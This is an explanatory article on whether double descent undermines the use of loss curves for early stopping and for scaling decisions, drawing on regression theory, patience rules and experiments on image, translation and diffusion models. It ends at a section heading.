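# Does double descent undermine the use of loss curves to decide when to stop training and where to scale?

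## What loss curves show and which decisions rest on them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the difference between its outputs and the right answers, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce that difference. The loss is the average difference, and a loss curve plots it against the length of training or the size of the network. People use loss curves to decide when to stop training and whether to spend more on a larger network, more data or longer training. Double descent, which researchers named in 2018, complicates both decisions. Error on unseen data can fall, rise and then fall again as a network grows or trains for longer, so a rising curve doesn't necessarily mean that the best point has passed.

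### A small training run

Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, published the log of a short training run. They trained a network with six convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They set aside 5,000 of the training images and trained on the rest for ten epochs, or full passes through the training data. They number the epochs from 0 to 9 in the log.

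| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8060 | 1.4998 | 44.01% |
| 1 | 1.2761 | 1.1801 | 56.88% |
| 2 | 0.9896 | 0.9389 | 66.94% |
| 3 | 0.8062 | 0.8489 | 70.79% |
| 4 | 0.6631 | 0.7718 | 73.67% |
| 5 | 0.5319 | 0.8143 | 73.40% |
| 6 | 0.4052 | 0.7733 | 74.77% |
| 7 | 0.2986 | 0.8657 | 74.45% |
| 8 | 0.2253 | 0.9494 | 74.31% |
| 9 | 0.1598 | 1.1255 | 73.60% |

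The training loss is the average error on the images that the network trains on. The error on a single image here is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, and one that gave every correct class a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The validation loss is the same average over the 5,000 held-out images, which are never used to update the weights but do guide decisions such as when to stop. Test error is the error on a further set of unseen examples, kept for the final result, and its curve behaves like that of validation loss. The validation set cannot also provide the final result, because the epoch with the lowest validation loss may be lowest partly by chance on those particular images.

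Training loss falls in every epoch. Validation loss falls with it until epoch 4, fluctuates for two epochs and ends 46% above its low. The network has begun to overfit, fitting details of the training images that do not carry over to other images. Yet validation accuracy is almost the same in epoch 4 (73.67%) and epoch 9 (73.60%). Erkek and colleagues say loss rises much more than accuracy falls because the later network gives high probabilities to some of its wrong answers, which a logarithmic loss penalises heavily. Anyone choosing an epoch from this log would pick epoch 4 by loss and epoch 6 by accuracy.

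### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The textbook explanation for such a fall and rise divides the error on unseen data into parts. Bias is the error from a model too limited, or too little trained, to fit the pattern in the data. Variance is the error from the model's sensitivity to its particular training sample. To separate them, imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source, training one network on each, and giving all the networks the same new example. The distance between their average answer and the truth is the bias, and the scatter of the answers around that average is the variance. For squared error the division is exact:

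expected error = bias² + variance + noise

The noise term is the unpredictability of the right answers themselves, which no model can remove.

A larger network can fit more patterns, which lowers its bias, but it can also fit more of the chance patterns in its sample, which raises its variance. As size increases, total error falls until variance grows faster than bias shrinks, then rises, giving a U-shaped curve. The evidence for this account has always been stronger for some methods than for others. *Neural networks and the bias/variance dilemma* (Geman and colleagues, 1992) is the classic source for neural networks. According to *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018), the 1992 experiments were convincing for two older methods, nearest-neighbour prediction and kernel regression, while for neural networks Geman and colleagues claimed that bias falls and variance rises with width.

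Early speech experiments show the U in practice. At the end of the 1980s, Morgan and Bourlard trained networks to recognise phonemes in recordings of spoken German (*Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*). With 5, 20, 50 and 200 hidden units (the network's internal computing elements), accuracy on held-out speech was 54.2%, 62.7%, 60.6% and 59.6%. Accuracy on the training data was highest, at 86.7%, for the largest network. The U is upside down here because the figures measure accuracy instead of error. It is also shallow, since the network with 200 units was only about three percentage points less accurate on held-out speech than the one with 20.

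The same U-shaped curve appears over training time. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* (1998) describes training in phases. At the start, the network has fitted very little, and bias makes up most of the error. As the weights grow larger and more varied, variance increases and eventually dominates. Neither dominates in the phase between, and the best stopping point is at the end of that phase.

Which network size performs best can also depend on how long training runs. Morgan and Bourlard trained networks well past their best point on an artificial problem with 16 classes. Between 5,000 and 10,000 passes through the data, held-out accuracy fell from 40.5% to 28.1% for a network with 128 hidden units, but only from 34.5% to 33.3% for one with 8. About a decade later, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, found that networks with far more units than they needed still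 generalised well if training stopped early. They suggested that large networks pass through stages similar to those of small ones, so stopping early can leave a large network performing about as well as a smaller one.

### The patience rule

If validation loss traces a U, the best time to stop is at the bottom, but the bottom has to be recognised from the losses measured so far. Morgan and Bourlard ended their speech runs when held-out performance stopped improving. Prechelt describes the basic method given in introductory texts at the time, which is to check the validation error every few epochs, stop as soon as it is higher than at the previous check, and keep the weights from that earlier check.

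He then explains why the recipe works badly. Real validation curves are jagged, partly because training moves the weights in finite steps and partly because a finite validation set only estimates the true error. One of his curves has 16 local minima before severe overfitting sets in at about epoch 400. The lowest, at epoch 205, is only 1.1% better than the first deep one, at epoch 45.

The patience rule is the usual remedy: it tolerates a set number of checks without improvement before it ends the run.

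1. Choose a check interval (often one epoch), a patience *P* and the smallest decrease that will count as an improvement. Set the best value so far to infinity and a counter to zero.
2. Train for one interval and measure the validation loss.
3. If the loss has improved on the best value, record it as the new best, save the weights and reset the counter to zero. The saved weights are the best checkpoint.
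4. If it has not improved, add one to the counter.
5. When the counter reaches *P*, stop and restore the best checkpoint. Until then, go back to step 2.

Keras, a popular software library, includes a component called *EarlyStopping* that implements this rule. It monitors validation loss by default and performs the restoration in step 5 only if the user enables it.

In the image run, the validation loss is lowest at epoch 4. With a patience of 3, the rule stops training after epoch 7, following three epochs without improvement, and restores the weights from epoch 4. Without restoration, the user would get the network from epoch 7, whose validation loss is 12% higher. Epoch 6 missed the best value by only 0.0015. A slightly lower loss there would have reset the patience counter and let the run continue through epoch 9.

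More patience requires more computation, and Prechelt measured how much it lowers test error in return. He compared 14 stopping criteria on 1,296 runs covering 12 problems. Some criteria stopped when validation error had risen over several successive five-epoch strips, which is close to patience. Others stopped when it exceeded its lowest value so far by a fixed percentage. The slowest criteria lowered test error by about 4% compared with the fastest, and took about four times as much training. The fastest matched the best result that any of the 14 criteria reached on the same run in roughly 60% of cases, and the slowest did so in about 80%. A further fall in error after the last criterion had stopped would not show up in these figures.

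Prechelt's validation curves had little in common. Some never fell below their first minimum, others fell below it much later, and a short early stretch seemed a poor guide to the rest of the curve. The one regularity he saw was that the later minima were not hugely different in validation error from the first. A rule that stops a little early may therefore miss the lowest error, but not by much.

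### Choosing where to scale

Loss curves also help people decide whether to use a larger model, more data or longer training. For a single run, they rely on rules of thumb. If training and validation loss have both levelled off at a high value, the network is probably too small. A low training loss with a much higher validation loss suggests a need for more data. If both losses are still falling, longer training should help.

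A failed guess is expensive with large models, so developers first train several small ones, plot their losses and extrapolate. The formula they fit to these small runs, called a scaling law, predicts loss from model size, data and training compute (the total amount of calculation). *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) used this method to plan Comet, a family of models trained on medical events. The developers fixed four compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each. For every budget they plotted loss against model size, fitted a parabola and took its lowest point. The four lowest points gave them a rule for how size and data should grow with compute, which they used to plan their three final models. These parabolas are U-shaped for a different reason from the curves above. Under a fixed budget a larger model can process fewer training examples,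 so the right-hand side of the U reflects too little training.

The way people read such plots has affected which models they build. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that developers should train very large language models on relatively little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) recounts that they tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and that it outperformed much larger models trained with the same compute.

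Small models can mislead for ordinary reasons, such as poor tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. The result depended most on how thoroughly they had tuned settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change. They could not recover a reliable trend with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. The trend was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Even a law that fits the small runs well may not hold for large ones, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out that planning a large run depends on the law holding at that size.

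### Double descent and the challenge to loss curves

Double descent is a pattern in which error on unseen data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named it in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, which plotted test error against the number of parameters and continued the plot beyond the usual U-shaped curve. Error peaked near the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model and its training procedure can only just fit all the training data. It then fell again, typically below the bottom of the U. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the pattern back to experiments that Vallet and colleagues published in 1989. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed that it can also occur within one training run. The paper calls the pattern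 over network size model-wise double descent and the pattern over training time epoch-wise double descent.

The challenge to loss curves can now be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A stopping rule or a size comparison uses only the part of the curve that someone has already measured. The patience rule uses the best value so far and the most recent checks, and a comparison of small models uses the sizes that the developers happened to train.
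2. This works only if the measured part settles the rest, at least to the extent of ruling out a much lower point further along.
3. Double descent supplies curves with two minima, and the second can be the lower one. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this over training time in image classifiers with 10% label noise, meaning that one training example in ten carried a wrong label.
4. Therefore a patience rule can stop a run too soon, and a size comparison can wrongly reject a larger model.

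Two training runs could have the same validation losses at every check until patience runs out, but differ if training continued. One loss would keep rising, while the other would fall below its earlier minimum. Because the stopping rule uses only the losses recorded before stopping, it stops both runs at the same point and restores the same epoch, which is the wrong one for the second run. The same argument applies to model size. A developer who tries three widths and sees error rise at the third will choose the second, even if a network ten times wider would have done better.

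How much stopping early hurts depends on the loss that training would reach later. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) proposes a rule aimed at the first local minimum. It calls early stopping "beneficial" when the expected loss at the stopping point is lower than the loss that training would reach if it continued indefinitely. If the expected loss at the stopping point is higher, continuing may be worthwhile.

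## Why error peaks when a model can only just fit its data

The clearest explanation of the peak comes from least-squares regression, which is simple enough that mathematicians can calculate its whole error curve. The same calculation shows under what conditions the second descent goes below the first minimum.

### Too few, just enough and more than enough features

Suppose there are *n* training examples. Each consists of *p* features (numbers that describe it) and an answer *y*, which is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise:

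*y* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β*ₚxₚ* + noise

Regression estimates the weights β by minimizing the squared error on the training examples. The number of weights, *p*, is the size of the model. The noise has variance *s*², and the signal has strength *r*², the sum of the squares of the true weights. The excess risk is the expected squared error on a new example, minus *s*².

With fewer features than examples, no set of weights fits every answer exactly, so the fit balances errors across the examples and much of the noise averages out. At the interpolation threshold, where the number of features *p* equals the number of examples *n*, exactly one set of weights fits everything, including the noise. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. *Surprises in High-Dimensional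 Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent reaches this solution if it starts with all weights at zero and takes small enough steps.

A single training example shows why error peaks at the threshold. With one feature, the fitted weight is *y*/*x*, which equals the true weight plus noise/*x*. If *x* is 0.1 and the noise is 1, the weight is wrong by 10. If the same example has ten features, nine of them around 1 in size, the smallest-norm solution divides the noise among all ten weights in proportion to their features. The error this noise causes in the weights has length |noise|/√(*x*₁² + … + *x*₁₀²), or about 0.33, so one small feature no longer matters much.

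With many examples, the singular values of the data play the role of *x*. They measure how strongly the training examples vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A fit divides the noise in each direction by that direction's singular value σᵢ. For independent features with variance 1, noise therefore adds *s*² × (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …) to the excess risk, and one tiny singular value can dominate the sum. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves that adding a feature never raises the smallest singular value while *p* is below *n*, and never lowers it once *p* has reached *n*. The smallest singular value is therefore lowest where the model can only just fit the data.

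Going past the threshold also adds bias. The *n* examples span only *n* of the *p* possible directions, and the smallest-norm solution puts no weight on the others. If the features are independent and equally scaled, the spanned directions contain on average a fraction *n*/*p* of the true weights' squared length, *r*². The remaining *r*²(1 − *n*/*p*) is the bias.

### The error curve in numbers

Hastie and colleagues derive the excess risk for large *n* and *p*, with features that are independent and have variance 1. Writing *g* for the ratio *p*/*n*:

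- for *g* < 1, excess risk = *s*²*g*/(1 − *g*)
- for *g* > 1, excess risk = *r*²(1 − 1/*g*) + *s*²/(*g* − 1)

Below the threshold all of the excess risk is variance. Above it, the first term is bias and the second is variance. With 100 examples, *s*² = 1 and *r*² = 5, the formulas give these values:

| Features (*p*) | *g* | Bias term | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
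| 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.0 | 10.45 |
| 200 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 |

The formulas are approximations for a finite sample, and they are least accurate near the peak. Belkin, Hsu and Xu derived the exact expected error for normally distributed features in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019). For this example, their result gives an excess risk of 10 at 90 features, where the approximation gives 9, and 11.6 at 110 features. The expected error is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 features.

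The curve descends a second time after its peak, but that is no reason to choose a large model. The lowest error in the second descent is about 3.5, near 181 features, and every model with 77 features or fewer has a lower error than that. Beyond 181 features the error rises again towards 5, the excess risk of always predicting zero.

There isn't really a first descent here either, since the error is lowest at the far left of the curve. This is because the set-up assumes that the true answer always depends on exactly the features that the model has. A larger *p* therefore spreads the same total signal over more unknown weights, without adding information that a smaller model lacked. Zhao (2026) works through the same derivation in *From Approximation to Emergence* and warns against reading double descent as a rule that larger models always generalise better.

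### When the second descent goes lower

A larger model can do better only if its extra features capture some of the missing signal. Hastie and colleagues also analyse a case where the answer depends on more features than the model has, and the missing share of the signal shrinks as (1 + *g*)⁻ᵃ as the model grows. If the signal is stronger than the noise and *a* is no larger than 1 + *s*²/*r*², the lowest error lies beyond the threshold. With the numbers used above and *a* = 1, the excess risk is 5 with no features, stays above 5 up to the threshold, and reaches a minimum of about 4.6 near 550 features, only about 8% lower than with no features.

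The order in which features are added can matter more than their number. Belkin, Hsu and Xu considered 40 examples and 100 available features, with *r*² = 1 and *s*² = 0.04. When they added features in random order, the expected squared error (noise included) was 1.04 with none, infinite around 40, and lowest, at 0.67, with all 100. They then assumed that the most useful features were known and added those first, with squared weights proportional to 1/*j*² for the *j*-th feature. Their formula then gives an error of about 0.12 with 14 features, compared with 0.67 for the full model. They regard the random order as closer to much of machine learning, where features are plentiful but individually weak.

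In this family of models, size helps most when every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, because each new feature helps to average out the noise. In the version that Hastie and colleagues solved, error falls continuously beyond the threshold and is lowest for an infinitely large model. They say this resembles the behaviour of neural networks more closely than the case with independent features does.

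### From regression to neural networks

When a neural network's first layer is random and frozen, training adjusts only the last layer. This is regression on the first layer's outputs, known as random features, so the model falls between ordinary regression and a fully trained network. In the 2018 paper that named double descent, Belkin and colleagues trained such models on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and the norm of the fitted weights peaked at the same place. In a one-dimensional example, they fitted curves through ten data points with 40 and with 4,000 random features. The curve with 4,000 was visibly smoother, and the norm of its weights (after scaling for the number of features) was 159, compared with 695 for the curve with 40.

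Belkin and colleagues then trained every weight in networks with a single hidden layer, using 4,000 images of digits. Error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, because the network had to fit ten outputs (one per class) for each image. By the same count, a network would need around a billion parameters to reach the threshold on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller than that, and Belkin and colleagues thought the U-shaped curve was the better guide for those networks. They suggested that researchers had overlooked the peak for so long because it occupies a narrow range of sizes, which a coarse set of model sizes can miss, and because the common practice of stopping training early tends to hide it.

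Measurements of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss, give some evidence that error peaks in trained networks for the same reason as in regression. The Hessian's small eigenvalues mark directions in which the weights can move a long way with little effect on the training loss, much as small singular values do in regression. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) measured the eigenvalues in networks of different sizes on three image datasets. Near the threshold, the smallest 0.5% of the eigenvalues accounted for at least 60% of the sum of all their reciprocals. A few weakly determined directions produced most of the peak, as the regression account would predict.

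Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the variance of random-feature models into parts due to the sampling of the data, the random initial weights and the labels. They found that bias falls steadily as the model widens, while variance, and therefore error, can become infinite at the threshold where the model can only just fit its data, even when the labels contain no noise.

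Regression is still an incomplete model of a neural network. Hastie and colleagues point out that the correspondence holds when training barely moves the weights from their initial values, whereas networks generally learn their features as they train. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses the similarity, showing double descent in both a linear model and ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network. It adds that larger models in the second descent fit the training data about as well as smaller ones but can be more compressible, which is similar to having a smaller norm. A November 2026 review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, concludes that researchers can characterise the peak rigorously in the solvable models but still lack a complete theory.

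### The experiments on larger networks

The best-known evidence from deep networks comes from a 2019 study by Nakkiran and colleagues, who trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the width of the layers up to the standard size. They gave 15% of the training images a wrong label and trained each network for 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual, so that the larger ones could fit even the wrong labels. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which training error approached zero, and then fell again.

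The peak moved towards larger networks when the training data was made harder to fit, either by adding label noise or by data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image. The authors interpret this as evidence that the peak follows the interpolation threshold rather than occurring at a fixed parameter count.

The main reason for caution about these results is that they depend on label noise. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, the error of the ResNets levelled off near the threshold and did not peak. Peaks did appear without added noise on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and in transformers (the networks behind today's language models) trained to translate from German to English and from English to French. Nakkiran and colleagues see label noise as a stand-in for a task that the model family cannot represent well. The regression formulas of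 Hastie and colleagues support this reading. When a model lacks some of the relevant features, the missing signal adds to *s*² exactly as if it were noise, so a peak can appear even when every label is correct.

The translation experiments also included a case in which more data made the result worse. Test loss was generally lower with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000, but it peaked at a larger model size. Some model sizes that were well past the peak with 4,000 samples were therefore close to it with 18,000, and their test loss was higher. Similarly, in the regression example, the excess risk of a model with 200 features rises from 3.5 with 100 examples to 9.5 with 180, then falls to 1.0 with 400. Loog and colleagues describe early work on smallest-norm regression that also plotted error against the number of examples, and they note that the important quantity is the sample size relative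 to the model's complexity.

All of these results are for networks at the end of training. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that many of the peaks disappear if the developer keeps the best checkpoint.

### Effective model complexity

A parameter count cannot locate the peak if augmentation and label noise can move it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined a measure that covers the whole training procedure. The effective model complexity of a procedure *T* is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

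EMC(*T*) = the largest *n* for which the average training error of *T* on *n* examples is at most ε

The average runs over random training sets from the data source, and ε is a small tolerance, set to 0.1 as a rule of thumb. For least-squares regression with noisy answers and a tolerance close to zero, the effective complexity is *p*. For a neural network, it depends on the architecture, the optimiser, the labels and the length of training. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so the measure also applies to peaks in error over training time.

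Their hypothesis compares this number with the actual number of training examples, *n*, and distinguishes three regimes:

- **Under-parameterised:** the effective complexity is sufficiently smaller than *n*, and any change that increases it lowers test error.
- **Critically parameterised:** the effective complexity is close to *n*, and a change that increases it may lower or raise test error.
- **Over-parameterised:** the effective complexity is sufficiently larger than *n*, and any change that increases it lowers test error.

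The hypothesis explains why width, augmentation, label noise and the amount of data all matter, since each changes either the effective complexity or *n*. It is weaker as a forecasting tool. Nakkiran and colleagues say that they have no principled way to choose ε, no formal definition of "sufficiently", and no full understanding of what sets the width of the critical interval. A developer who sees error rise with model size can infer that the model is in the critical regime, but cannot tell from the hypothesis how much larger the model must be to leave it or how far error will then fall. The hypothesis applies to neural networks on natural data, so the regression curve that turns upwards again after 181 features does not refute it. That curve does show that the claim about the over-parameterised regime is not mathematically necessary.

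### A peak that lies out of reach

Research from 2026 on diffusion models shows how wide the critical interval can be. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Developers train it to predict the noise they add to real images, which is a regression problem. Each image appears many times with different noise, so there are two sample sizes, the number of images (*n*) and the number of noise samples per image (*m*).

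Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, solved a version of this problem with *p* random features. Test loss falls until *p* is about *n*, rises to a peak at *p* = *nm*, where the model can fit every pair of image and noise, and then falls again. With one noise sample per image, it ends below the first minimum, as in the favourable cases of ordinary regression, but with more noise samples per image it levels off above that minimum.

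Their explanation is that the noisy copies of each training image form a cluster around it. A model large enough to fit all the clusters learns to turn any noisy image back into one of the training images, so it memorises them instead of learning what they have in common. After the peak, variance falls, as it does in regression, but bias grows because extra capacity brings the model closer to memorisation, which is the wrong target.

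They checked the theory on U-Nets, the image networks that many diffusion models use. They trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on small greyscale photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. Test loss peaked roughly where the number of parameters equalled the number of images times the noise samples per image times the pixels per image. For 2,048 images with eight noise samples each, that is about 17 million parameters. After the peak, test loss again stayed above its first minimum.

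In practice *m* is the number of epochs, often around 2,000. If real networks behave like the solvable model, test loss starts to rise at about one two-thousandth of the size at which it would peak. Developers would then see only the rising part of the curve, and they would gain nothing by enlarging an unregularised model past the peak. The experiments used a single dataset and networks much smaller than the leading image generators. Urfin and colleagues found that large models perform best when regularisation or early stopping limits memorisation.

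There may also be more than one peak. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) finds that when a training set combines several sources, the statistical differences between them determine how many interpolation thresholds there are and at what model sizes they occur. A developer training on mixed data may therefore see error peak again after passing one peak.

### The peak as the cost of choosing one model

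A different account starts from data compression. A model that gives probability *p* to the correct label can encode that label in −ln *p* units of information, so test loss is also an average code length. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, use this equivalence to bound the excess test loss of a trained network by the sum of four terms:

- the change in the network's excess loss when data from the closest distribution that the model family can represent are replaced by the real data;
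- the unavoidable worst-case cost of not knowing which member of the family produced the data;
- the extra cost of starting from a particular set of prior assumptions about the weights;
- the gap between using one fitted network and averaging the predictions of many networks, each weighted by its fit to the data and its prior probability.

The unavoidable loss never falls as the model family grows, so it cannot explain a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel attribute the peak largely to the gap between one network and the weighted average. Near the threshold, the data barely determine the weights, and a single fit gives one arbitrary answer.

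To test this, they trained five-layer image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with every label replaced at random. Random labels can't be predicted, so the lowest achievable test loss is that of a uniform guess, ln 10 or 2.303. Random labels also make the first of their four terms zero. At a width of 14, near the threshold, individually trained networks were confidently wrong, with an average test loss of 8.659, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. An approximate weighted average built from eight long sampling runs had a loss of 2.303. With only 20% of the labels randomised, the single networks again had a pronounced peak in test loss, but the weighted average did not.

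This agrees with the regression account, in which the peak comes from variance, because averaging many fits reduces variance. Nakkiran and colleagues had also found that combining several networks helps considerably near the threshold. But simply averaging ordinary trained networks works less well. With 20% label noise, Cheng and Spiegel's error curve fell steadily with width only when they averaged at least 32 networks, and with fully random labels a smaller peak remained after averaging 16. Their theory also gives only an upper limit on the loss. They did not measure the second, third or fourth term directly, and they do not claim that the gap dominates in every setting.

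## Why error can fall, rise and fall again during one training run

The peaks in the previous section came from comparing finished networks of different sizes. A stopping rule is applied to a single network of fixed size, so a second descent during training needs its own explanation. One main candidate is that training a model for longer, like increasing its size, makes it more complex. The other is that a network learns different patterns at different speeds, and each pattern has its own best time to stop training.

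### Small, medium and large networks

Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and recorded test error throughout training. The shape of the curve depended on width. In narrow networks, which never came close to fitting the training data, test error fell for the whole run. In medium-width networks, which could only just fit the data by the end, test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve, so stopping early gave the best result. In wide networks, test error fell, rose to a peak around the time training error approached zero, and then fell again.

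They repeated the experiment with three optimisers (the algorithms that turn measured errors into weight changes) and three ways of adjusting the learning rate during training. The second descent appeared reliably, and the timing of the peak moved with when the network fitted its training data.

The second descent depended on label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues list no case of epoch-wise double descent without added noise, even for CIFAR-100 and the translation tasks, where a peak had appeared with the original labels when they compared networks of different sizes. On this evidence, the effect over training time requires noisier labels than the effect over model size.

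### Longer training as extra complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the three patterns to the rise in effective model complexity during training. After a few epochs, even a wide network can fit very few examples, so it starts in the under-parameterised regime. With more training, it crosses the threshold into the over-parameterised regime, where further training helps again. A medium network ends its run near the threshold, and a narrow one never reaches it.

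This explanation has a gap. In regression, a model well past the threshold does better because it spreads the noise over more weights, but a single training run adds no weights. For the same reasoning to apply, the network must first fit the wrong labels in a way that damages its other predictions, then adjust its weights so that those labels do less damage.

Some measurements suggest that this rearrangement takes place. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured how sharply the loss rises around each training image. In networks large enough to pass the interpolation threshold, sharpness fell, rose and fell again during training. Across network sizes, sharpness peaked at the threshold, and the peak was much larger around images with wrong labels. The fit therefore becomes smoother late in training, but the measurements don't show why it didn't do so earlier.

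### Fast and slow features

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue that the error curve over training time is the sum of several ordinary U-shaped curves that reach their lowest points at different times, and that its resemblance to model-wise double descent is misleading.

They begin with linear regression trained by gradient descent, with all weights starting at zero and far more examples than features. Every step closes a fixed share of the distance between a weight and its final fitted value. That share is η*sᵢ*², where η is the step size and *sᵢ* is the standard deviation of feature *i* (in the previous section, *s* described the noise instead). After *t* steps, a fraction (1 − η*sᵢ*²)ᵗ of the distance remains. Feature *i* then adds this amount to the test error:

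*Uᵢ*(*t*) = *sᵢ*²θᵢ²(1 − η*sᵢ*²)²ᵗ + *v*(1 − (1 − η*sᵢ*²)ᵗ)²

Here θᵢ is the feature's true weight and *v* is the variance of the noise divided by the number of examples. The first term is bias, the part of the signal the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks with every step. The second is variance, the noise the model has fitted, and it grows towards *v*. Their sum is U-shaped and is lowest when the remaining fraction has fallen to *v*/(*sᵢ*²θᵢ² + *v*). Features with a large standard deviation reach this point sooner.

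The total test error is approximately the sum of these curves plus a constant for the noise in new examples. Heckel and Yilmaz checked this formula by simulating a regression with 700 features and 4,200 examples and averaging 100 runs. The formula slightly underestimated the error but followed its course well.

### A worked example with two features

Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate the formula with two features. The fast one has θ = 1.5 and *s* = 1, the slow one has θ = 10 and *s* = 0.15, and both have a step size of 0.05. The two features carry equal signal, since *s*²θ² is 2.25 in each case, but the model learns the first about 44 times as fast. Suppose that *v* = 1, so that fully absorbing the noise in one feature costs 1, compared with 2.25 for not learning the feature at all. Leaving out the constant noise term, the formula gives these values:

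| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.250 | 2.250 | 4.500 |
| 27 | 0.703 | 2.118 | 2.821 |
| 58 | 0.906 | 1.979 | 2.885 |
| 92 | 0.982 | 1.839 | 2.821 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 1.227 | 2.227 |
| 1,047 | 1.000 | 0.692 | 1.692 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.993 |

The fast feature is at its best at step 23, then begins to fit noise. The slow feature keeps improving, but from step 27 to step 58 it improves too slowly to offset the noise, so the sum rises. By step 58 the fast feature has fit most of the noise it ever will. The slow feature's improvement then outweighs the remaining increase in noise, and the sum falls to a second minimum 40% below the first.

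The sum reaches its first minimum at step 27 and does not drop below it until step 92. A patience rule that checks the error at every step, with a patience of less than 65, therefore stops before then and restores the weights from step 27, where the error is two-thirds higher than at step 1,047.

These differences would be harder to see on a real validation curve. With 100 examples, *v* = 1 implies a noise variance of 100, which adds a constant 100 to the validation loss, so the two minima would be only about 1% apart. The differences are easier to see when many features are learned at each speed, because their error curves add up while the noise variance stays the same.

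The example needs a lot of noise as well as a difference in speed to produce a peak. If *v* is below about 0.73, the slow feature always improves faster than the fast one deteriorates, and the sum has a single minimum. The need for noise fits the finding that second descents in image classifiers depend on label noise.

Giving each feature its own step size removes the peak and improves the result. If the slow feature's step size rises from 0.05 to about 2.22, both curves reach their lowest point at step 23, where the sum is 1.38. This is 18% below the original run's second minimum, and training reaches it in about one forty-fifth of the steps. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that lining up the minima this way gives the lowest error any choice of step sizes can achieve under their formula. On this account, a second descent indicates a badly balanced training procedure, and correcting the balance works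 better than waiting for the second descent.

### Changing the speeds in neural networks

In a neural network, the parts that learn at different speeds can be whole layers. Heckel and Yilmaz proved an upper limit on the test error of a network with two layers of weights. The limit has the same form as the regression formula, a collection of overlapping U-shaped curves whose timing depends on the step sizes and starting weights of the two layers. The proof requires an extremely wide network, whose width grows at least as the tenth power of the number of examples, although they say this could be improved.

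They then trained a two-layer network on simulated data with no noise in the answers. With the same step size for both layers, the test error fell, rose and fell again. With a step size 80 times smaller for the second layer, the test error had only one descent and reached a lower minimum.

In a more practical test, they trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. At the start of training, they measured how strongly the outputs responded to changes in each layer's weights. The final layer accounted for most of the strongest responses, so with a common step size it learned faster than the convolutional layers before it. When they reduced only the final layer's step size, the second descent disappeared and the best test error over the run improved. Reducing the step size in the later half of ResNet-18 also removed the second descent in that network.

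These experiments test the speed account most directly, since changing the relative speeds made the peak disappear. But they don't rule out the complexity account, because slowing some layers could also change when the network can fit the wrong labels. Heckel and Yilmaz have no theory for the two convolutional networks, and they say the simpler cases inspired their changes to the step sizes.

### Features at several scales

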